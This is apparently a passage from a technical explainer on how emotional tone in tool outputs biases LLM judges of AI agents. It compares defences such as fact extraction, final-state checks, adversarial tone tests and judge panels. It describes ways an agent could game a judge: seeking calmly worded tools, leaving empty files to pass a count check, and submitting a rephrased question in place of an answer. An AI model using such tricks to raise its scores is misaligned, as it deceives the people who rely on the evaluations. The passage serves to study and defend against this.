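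It is safer to restrict the form to values the extractor can copy, such as numbers, names, error codes and the official log level. A program can confirm that each value appears in the original text. This catches invented values, but not omitted ones or a number copied into the wrong field. For tools with a stable output format, a program can also do the extraction, for example by looking for two numbers around the word "of", and capital letters won't affect the result.

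Free text such as a web page is harder to fit into a form, so an evaluator can instead have a model rewrite it in neutral language, which can preserve facts that nobody anticipated. But calm and urgent versions of the same page will rarely be identical after rewriting, so the guarantee no longer holds. The rewriter may also change the facts, as the model that reworded scientific sentences for Chen and colleagues often did. If a rewriter changes "may have failed" to "failed", it removes a hedge that an honest agent was right to report.

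Even imperfect neutral rewriting can help when ranking agents. If the same model rewrites every agent's tool outputs, the judge sees all the runs in a similar style. Any shift in severity that this style causes is then about the same for every agent and hardly affects a ranking by average score.

Neither method suits a criterion that depends on tone, such as whether a reply calmed a furious customer. An evaluator can grade that criterion in a separate call that includes the original email, and give the judge only the extracted facts for the other criteria.

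Tone can also bypass the extractor through the agent's own words. An agent that reads tool output in capitals may write in its reasoning that the backup has failed catastrophically, and a judge that sees the reasoning will be exposed to the same alarm. The evaluator could omit the reasoning or extract facts from it too. The agent's reply must stay unchanged because it is the work being evaluated, and an alarmist reply about two locked files may well deserve a lower score.

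### Withholding tool text

The simplest way to stop a judge from reacting to tool text is to leave the text out. Kumar and colleagues measured what a judge loses when it can't see the material behind an answer, such as a source article or retrieved passages. On seven public datasets, they gave the same judge the same instructions and varied only whether it saw that material.

In one of their examples, a user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a house. The system under evaluation retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts, since the reply was fluent and appropriately cautious. When the same judge could also see the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

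Kumar and colleagues tested judges on claims that people had checked against source documents. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source was far better than the best one without it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

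Withholding can do more damage when a system acts on the judge's comments. In one test, language models wrote responses to instructions with several requirements, received a judge's feedback and revised their work. A program then checked how many requirements the revision met:

| Feedback to the model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Comments from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
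| No comments, only a request to revise | 87% |
| An exact list of the unmet requirements | 90% |

Further rounds of comments from the judge that saw only the response made the work even worse. Few real judges know so little about the task, but a judge that saw the user's request without the requirements did nearly as much harm. The score also fell below its starting point on factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the source. On arithmetic, the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

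The same thing could happen in the backup example. A judge that hasn't seen the tool's output might mark the warning about two missing files as confusing and unsupported. If the agent learns from such feedback, it will stop mentioning the files.

Withholding the source lowered balanced accuracy by about 20 points. In Zhou and colleagues' study of safety judges, changes in tone alone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts on the most vulnerable LLM judges. The comparison is crude because the tasks differ, but it suggests that in pass-or-fail grading, withholding tool outputs would usually reduce accuracy much more than tone does. The answer is less clear for pairwise judging, where some tests have found large effects of tone. A judge without tool outputs also can't check an agent's claims against them, so training on its scores could directly reward false claims.

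An evaluator can show the judge only part of the tool text. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, judges that saw only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as judges that saw all of it. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Sending the judge only the relevant lines of a long log would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly and remove many alarming messages about other things.

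In the backup run, though, the relevant line is the one in capitals. Selection reduces irrelevant tone in the context but doesn't change the tone of the decisive evidence, so an evaluator may also want to extract the facts from the selected lines. Kumar and colleagues selected the parts of the source closest to the claims being checked. That method could miss what an agent left out. If the agent never mentions the disk, the line about read errors isn't close to any of its claims.

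Another option is to replace the source with a good reference answer, which contains no alarmed messages. This worked for questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable, a judge with only a reference did no better than a judge with neither reference nor source (0.552 against 0.565). Giving the judge a reference as well as the true article removed 82% of the improvement in precision that the article had brought. For the backup run, a reference would probably help the judge decide whether two files were missing, but it might make the judge penalise sensible advice that differed from the reference.

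Kumar and colleagues also tested an alternative to LLM judges that resembles fact extraction. They used a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another to link each claim in an answer to the source sentences that support or contradict it. This method found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries that paraphrased their source, its balanced accuracy was only 0.522. The model also takes the original sentences as input, so their tone may still affect it.

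Kumar and colleagues' measurements are more convincing than their theory. They wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met their standard, although 50 went in the predicted direction. They used articles, questions and instructions, not logs from agents' tools, and didn't vary the tone. The large gap between judges with and without a source should also apply to agents, since a judge of the backup run can't guess how many files the tool failed to copy without seeing the source. The 11% figure is much less likely to apply unchanged.

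### Checking the final state

A program can ignore the tool's message and inspect what the agent left behind. For the backup run, it could count the files in the backup folder and compare each one with the original. Like withholding, this keeps the tool's wording out of the result, but it also gives the evaluator independent evidence of what happened. If the backup tool prints "done" even when the backup fails, this check can catch a failure that a judge relying on the message would miss.

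Kumar and colleagues relied on programs in their revision tests for a related reason. If one judge comments on the work and a similar judge grades the revision, they may make the same mistakes, and the grade can rise as the work gets worse. The file count doesn't share the judge's mistakes. Using it for the part of the score it can measure would remove an agent's incentive to seek out calmly worded tools to raise that part.

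The final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. In Mohammadi's refund example, the customer receives the right amount whether or not the agent checked their eligibility first. The backup folder contains 38 files whether or not the agent told the user about the other two.

Checking too late can also produce a wrong verdict. If another program releases the two locked files an hour later and the next scheduled backup copies them, the check will find 40 files and the agent's accurate report will look false. The evaluator has to save the system's state when the run ends, or run each test in an isolated copy of the system that nothing else can change.

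Agents can also exploit a weak check. For example, a check that only counts files would pass a folder with 38 real files and two empty ones. Comparing the contents prevents this, but someone has to think of the trick first. The main drawback of final-state checks is that someone has to anticipate such tricks again for every new task.

The two approaches work well together when a program establishes the facts and the judge assesses what the agent did with them. The program would report that the backup folder contains 38 of 40 files and name the two that are missing. Instead of the backup tool's message, the judge would receive these facts, the error code, the manual's neutral definition of the code, and the agent's reply. It could then grade how honestly the reply describes the backup and how good its advice is, and only the reply's tone could affect the grade.

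## Testing and correcting judges with adversarial tone

Evaluators who give the judge only extracted facts still have to check that the extraction works. Many others will keep showing judges raw logs because it is simpler. Both groups need to know how much tone affects their own judge's verdicts. Nobody has published such a measurement for tool outputs, but methods for doing so exist.

### The missing experiment

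The experimenter starts with finished trajectories that people have graded, about half good and half bad, so that verdicts can change in both directions. The trajectories should come from several agents and several kinds of tool, since a judge may react differently to a web page than to a line with an exit code. As in the paired test, the experimenter changes only the tool outputs, and the judge grades each version in a fresh context.

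| Version | Tool output in the backup run |
|---|---|
| Neutral | exit code 3, 2 of 40 files not copied |
| Repeat | The neutral line again, unchanged |
| Reworded | files not copied: 2 of 40; exit code: 3 |
| Cheerful | Exit code 3! 2 of 40 files not copied! :) |
| Alarmed | EXIT CODE 3!! 2 OF 40 FILES NOT COPIED!! |
| Urgent | Quick, quick! Exit code 3, 2 of 40 files not copied! |
| Added claim | exit code 3, 2 of 40 files not copied, already verified |
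| Changed fact | exit code 3, 20 of 40 files not copied |

Running the judge again on the same input measures the noise floor, and running it on a reworded version shows whether rewording alone affects the judge. A version with an added claim provides a comparison for the effects of tone. A version with a changed fact, which should turn a pass into a fail, checks that the judge uses the tool-output line at all. Urgency is the hardest tone to write because words like "urgent" and "immediately" suggest a deadline, which is a claim.

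People who don't know which version is the original then compare each pair and note any fact that appears in only one. They have to be strict because the effect may be small. If 2% of verdicts change when the tone is rewritten and 0.5% change by chance, rewrites that accidentally alter a relevant fact in 1.5% of pairs could explain the whole difference. Finding no faulty rewrites in a random sample of 200 pairs wouldn't rule this out, because the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. It is more efficient to check every pair in which the verdict changed, mixed with pairs in which it didn't so that the checkers can't tell which are which.

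Counting flips in each direction isn't enough to tell a severity shift from a loss of accuracy. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good runs and 10% of bad ones when the tool outputs are neutral. If an alarmed tone lowers these figures to 85% and 5%, the judge has become stricter, but the gap between them is still 80 points. If the figures become 85% and 15%, the gap shrinks to 70 points and the judge has become less accurate.

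To test whether tone changes a ranking of agents, the experimenter can pick a tone for each agent at random, recalculate the ranking from the verdicts already collected, and repeat this thousands of times. Giving every agent's tool outputs an alarmed tone would hide the problem, because a uniform shift in scores leaves the order by average score unchanged. Repeating the procedure with a random choice between each agent's neutral and repeat verdicts shows how often the order changes by chance.

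The experiment should also include pairwise comparisons between runs of nearly equal quality. Each pair should be judged twice, with the alarmed outputs in one run the first time and in the other run the second time. Based on the tests on restyled answers, a large effect is most likely in these comparisons.

### How many trajectories it needs

Suppose alarm changes 2% of initially correct verdicts and plain repetition changes 0.5%. The McNemar test uses only the trajectories in which one of the two changed the verdict and the other didn't. If the changes are independent, the probabilities are

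p₁ = 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0199 (only the alarmed version changed it)

p₂ = 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0049 (only the repeat changed it)

Let d = p₁ + p₂ = 0.0248 and δ = p₁ − p₂ = 0.015. The usual approximation for the number of pairs is

n = (1.96√d + 0.842√(d − δ²))² / δ² = 0.1942 / 0.000225 ≈ 863,

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 863 initially correct verdicts, the experimenter can expect about 17 changes under alarm alone and 4 on repetition alone. For counts this small it is worth checking the approximation. Calculated directly, the chance of detection is about 82% with the mid-p version of the test and 77% with the exact version.

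If the judge is right 90% of the time, it takes 959 trajectories to get 863 correct verdicts. Testing three tones with the Holm correction raises the critical z-value for the smallest p-value from 1.96 to 2.39, which increases the number of trajectories needed to 1,280. With eight versions of each trajectory, the judge gives 10,240 verdicts, but having people grade the 1,280 trajectories will probably cost more than running the judge. With the 400 trajectories in the earlier worked example, the test would reliably detect only flip rates of about 3.4% or higher.

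Assuming independence is cautious because chance changes tend to fall on borderline cases, where tone may also change the verdict. If every verdict that changed on repetition also changed under alarm, 521 correct verdicts would be enough. A noisier judge requires a larger sample because small effects are harder to detect. Detecting the same difference of 1.5 points above a noise floor of 5% takes about 3,800 correct verdicts. Similar trajectories also increase the number needed, since they provide less information than unrelated ones. If the 1,280 trajectories were ten runs each of 128 tasks, and flips within a task had a correlation of 0.1, the experimenter would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many.

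### Searching for the worst wording

A fixed set of rewrites tests a judge only on the wordings its designers included. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for 12 biases and finds that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remain highly susceptible to several. The list includes sentiment but not urgency, so a judge could pass every test and still react to urgent wording in a log. Tests with a fixed set also tend to report averages, but an agent in training repeats whichever behaviour gets the most reward, so what matters is how the judge responds to the worst wording the agent can produce.

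*BiasScope* (2026) replaces the fixed list with an automated search. A teacher model adds simple biases to a dataset to make the judge err. The judge's mistakes point to further possible biases, which a second phase validates. The researchers also used this method to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of an existing benchmark, on which even powerful judges had error rates above 50%. Because the items were built to be difficult, this figure is weak evidence of how often a judge errs in ordinary use. It is closer to the error rate an agent could cause by optimising against the judge.

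A search for tones that sway the judge would generate many rewordings of the same tool outputs, discard those that change the facts, and use the judge's verdicts to decide which kinds to explore further. The wording with the largest effect then needs a second test on new trajectories, because a large enough search will find an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose a tester tries 100 harmless wordings on 200 trajectories each, and the judge changes 0.5% of its verdicts by chance. There is an 85% probability that at least one wording will appear to change 2% or more of the verdicts.

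The search also selects for wordings that get past the fact check. If a model does the checking, the surviving wordings may be ones with added claims that it missed, so people should inspect them.

A fair comparison of two judges requires searching equally hard for wordings that sway each one. If 1% of candidate wordings sway each judge, a search of 10 candidates finds one about 10% of the time and a search of 300 about 95% of the time, so the judge that faced the shorter search would look more robust even though both are equally vulnerable. Each judge needs its own search, because wordings tuned to one may not work on the other, but both searches should use the same trajectories, number of attempts and stopping rule.

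*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined attacks meant to make chat models produce harmful text, with judges deciding whether each attack had succeeded. It shows how much results can be distorted when some attacks make more attempts than others. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

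When a judge's weights are public, a tester can look inside the model for sensitivity to style. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) identifies a direction in a judge's internal activations along which bias concentrates. A tester could check whether alarmed tool outputs move the activations along this direction too. But one of the study's edits adds a claim by inserting an academic citation, so the direction may not represent style alone.

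### Learning from disagreements with people

*Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from the judge's mistakes instead of a list of suspected biases. It examines cases in which people and the judge preferred different answers and searches for features that could have influenced the judge's choice. To measure each feature's strength, it edits the feature in cases where people and the judge agreed and counts how often the judge's verdict changes. This measure resembles the flip rate, since the human preference serves as the correct verdict.

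The preprint of November 2026 drew on 1,830 cases in which the human raters unanimously disagreed with the judge, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Averaged over judges, the reversal rates were:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
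| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The figure for professional tone is far above the roughly 2% that tone-only wrappers produced on safety judges. Much of the gap could come from the question format, since these judges chose between two answers. Some of these edits probably change content too. A "comprehensive" list may contain more than the original answer, and an answer edited to focus on implementation almost certainly does. A professional tone had almost no effect when models chose between two identical tools, so applying the 15.4% to tool outputs would require a test first.

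The same project corrects verdicts by regression, without retraining the judge. A simple correction of this kind subtracts the effect of tone from the verdict's log-odds. Suppose the judge prefers run A with probability 60%, or log-odds of 0.405. If paired tests show that calm tool outputs add 0.5 to a run's log-odds, and only A has them, the corrected log-odds are −0.095, or a probability of 48%. The correction therefore reverses the preference.

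The estimate of 0.5 has to come from paired edits, because an estimate from a regression on ordinary logs would subtract some of the agent's real merit along with the bias. Even a well-estimated correction is an average, so it would be too large for a tool whose tone doesn't affect the judge and too small for one whose tone affects it strongly. The correction in the preprint fixed only about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias.

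### Changing the judge's instructions

Evaluators more often try to fix a judge through its prompt. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the training study with the same title) compares nine strategies on five judges. In the most thorough strategy in the table, the judge reasons step by step, scores five criteria, and compares the answers in both orders, and differing verdicts count as a tie. The table shows the judges' agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, which contains ordinary chatbot answers, and LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially attractive.

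| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined strategy | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The strategy helped three judges on MT-Bench and hurt three on LLMBar. Ties explain much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, but on LLMBar one answer is always better, so a judge that declares a tie is always wrong. Tuning a judge on one kind of data could easily make it worse on another.

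Better agreement with people also didn't mean less bias. Soumik gave the judges pairs with identical content, one formatted with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose, and measured bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for prose. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 with the plain prompt and +0.73 with the combined strategy, even though that strategy raised its agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the score to +0.49, the best result for this judge but still a strong preference for formatting. In the mathematics grading experiment, however, reasoning made some judges more receptive to persuasive sentences. Soumik didn't test emotional tone or formality.

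GPT-4o scored only +0.10 on formatting, yet it reversed 39.4% of its verdicts in *Auditing the Judge* when an answer became a comprehensive list. The model version and the edits may differ between the two tests, but the contrast suggests that one test isn't enough to show a judge is free of style bias.

### Judging again with the facts changed

Another defence changes the reference answer and checks whether the verdict changes too. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) has the judge grade each answer twice, once against the true reference and once against a deliberately false one. A correct answer that doesn't try to manipulate the judge should pass the first time and fail the second. The system flags any answer that passes both times as an attack, because the judge approved it regardless of which reference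 was used.

The attack submitted a rephrased version of the question in place of an answer, on 600 questions from six datasets. GPT-4o accepted 95.8% of these under ordinary grading. Under the second grading, it classified all the submissions as correct, wrong or an attack with 96.3% accuracy. Weaker models benefited less, and Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 20.2% of correct answers under the second grading, down from 89.3%.

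The instructions probably make the problem look worse and the solution look more effective than they are. The ordinary prompt told the judge to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", which a rephrased question arguably does. The second prompt explicitly told it to accept rephrasings, so the judge exposed the attack by doing what the prompt said. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect an attack that its prompt doesn't describe.

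The method would also miss most tone contamination. A judge that takes off 0.2 points for capitals still responds to the facts, so it would pass the agent's report when 2 files are missing and fail it when 20 are. A version of the method for tone would have the judge also grade a neutrally worded copy with the same facts, and a person would decide when the two verdicts differ. This doubles the number of verdicts, but if they differ in 2% of runs, only about 200 runs in 10,000 would go to human review.

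### Repeated votes and panels

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance recommends running the judge repeatedly on the same output, measuring its agreement with human experts after correcting for chance, and using several judges. It also suggests giving each judge a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Single-criterion judges suit cases like the furious email, where tone matters to only some of the criteria.

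The first two checks can miss a steady reaction to tone. A judge that always takes off 0.2 points for capitals is perfectly consistent, and it will agree well with experts if few runs in the test set contain capitals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, makes the general point that systematic bias escapes reliability analysis. If a judge's score is off by a fixed bias b plus random error with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of k independent scores is

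b² + σ²/k.

With b = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, one score has an expected squared error of 0.29, and the average of 25 scores has one of 0.05. The bias accounts for 0.04 of that 0.05, and averaging more scores will not reduce that part.

Repeated votes don't even remove much of the other error, because a judge tends to make the same mistake each time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took the majority of several verdicts from the same model. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97.

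Using different models helps more, but less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. This is the same correction as for similar trajectories. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, it gives 2.18. Even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

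The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, since an evaluator may not know in advance which judge is best, and the average member scored 67.5%. Kohli also drew a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, where a shared "error" may be a defensible reading. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and how accurate independent judges would have been.

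Panels did better in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, where groups of three different models reduced the average bias by 37.0% in sentiment ratings and 34.6% in toxicity ratings, compared with a single judge. Two judges also helped, and going beyond three added little. Averaging scores can reduce bias in a way that Kohli's majority votes can't, because the biases of a lenient judge and a strict one partly cancel out.

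How much a panel helps with tone therefore depends on whether its judges react alike. If three judges take off 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 points for alarm, their average takes off 0.2. If one of them rewards alarm, the average moves closer to zero. The safety-judge results are somewhat encouraging, because the wrapper that most misled GPT-4o-mini hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose three judges are right about a run and alarm flips each one's verdict 2% of the time. If the flips are independent, the majority changes in only 0.12% of cases, but if they always fall on the same runs, it changes in 2%. Kohli's correlations cover errors of every kind, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth. Running the missing experiment with several judges on the same trajectories would show this.

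Averaging scores over paraphrases can help with tone if the evaluator paraphrases the tool outputs rather than the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions averages out the quirks of particular wordings but leaves any capitals in the tool outputs unchanged. If the judge grades every run with its tool outputs reworded in the same set of tones, and the evaluator averages the scores, no agent gains from having calmer tools.

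A second model can also audit the first one's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and four biases, none of them emotional tone. GPT-4o was the most effective auditor against three of the four, including deference to authority, but GLM-5 was better against sycophancy. A model's own resistance to a bias didn't predict how well it caught that bias in another model. An auditor that reads only the judge's explanation can't detect the influence of tone if the explanation omits it, and judges often leave out irrelevant influences.

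### Judges outside the conditions they were tested in

A judge that passes all these tests may still fail on different material. Researchers usually validate safety judges on ordinary harmful and harmless replies, where the judges agree closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected replies from four chat models under several kinds of attack and compared four judges with 6,642 human-verified labels. On a balanced subset, many of the judges performed close to random guessing, and moving the threshold between safe and harmful didn't help. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge rated a random harmful reply as more harmful than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

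"Coin flip" overstates how inaccurate the judges are in general. To save on labelling, the researchers kept only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed the clear refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the harmless replies most likely to fool a judge. But training on a judge's scores has a similar effect, because it leaves the evaluator with outputs that the judge already scores highly. The judge's accuracy on a random sample of earlier runs may then be a poor guide to its accuracy on those outputs.

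Adding judges didn't solve this problem either, because on some kinds of request the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Precision correction has a similar limit. If a judge passes 60 of 100 runs and people confirm 80% of the passes in a sample, about 48 of those 60 runs are good. This correction doesn't count good runs that the judge failed. But suppose precision is 90% for runs with calm tool outputs and 70% for runs with alarmed ones. Applying 80% to every agent would underrate an agent whose tool outputs are calm and overrate one whose tool outputs are alarmed. The evaluator would need to estimate precision separately for each kind of run, using human labels for both.

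The tone test should therefore use logs from the tools the agents will call, and include runs from late in training if the judge supplies the reward. Developers should also repeat the test when they change the judge. Yang and colleagues found that no judge was best on all four of their datasets, and that newer releases of one commercial model family were not reliably better than older ones. The newest release that they tested from that family still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.
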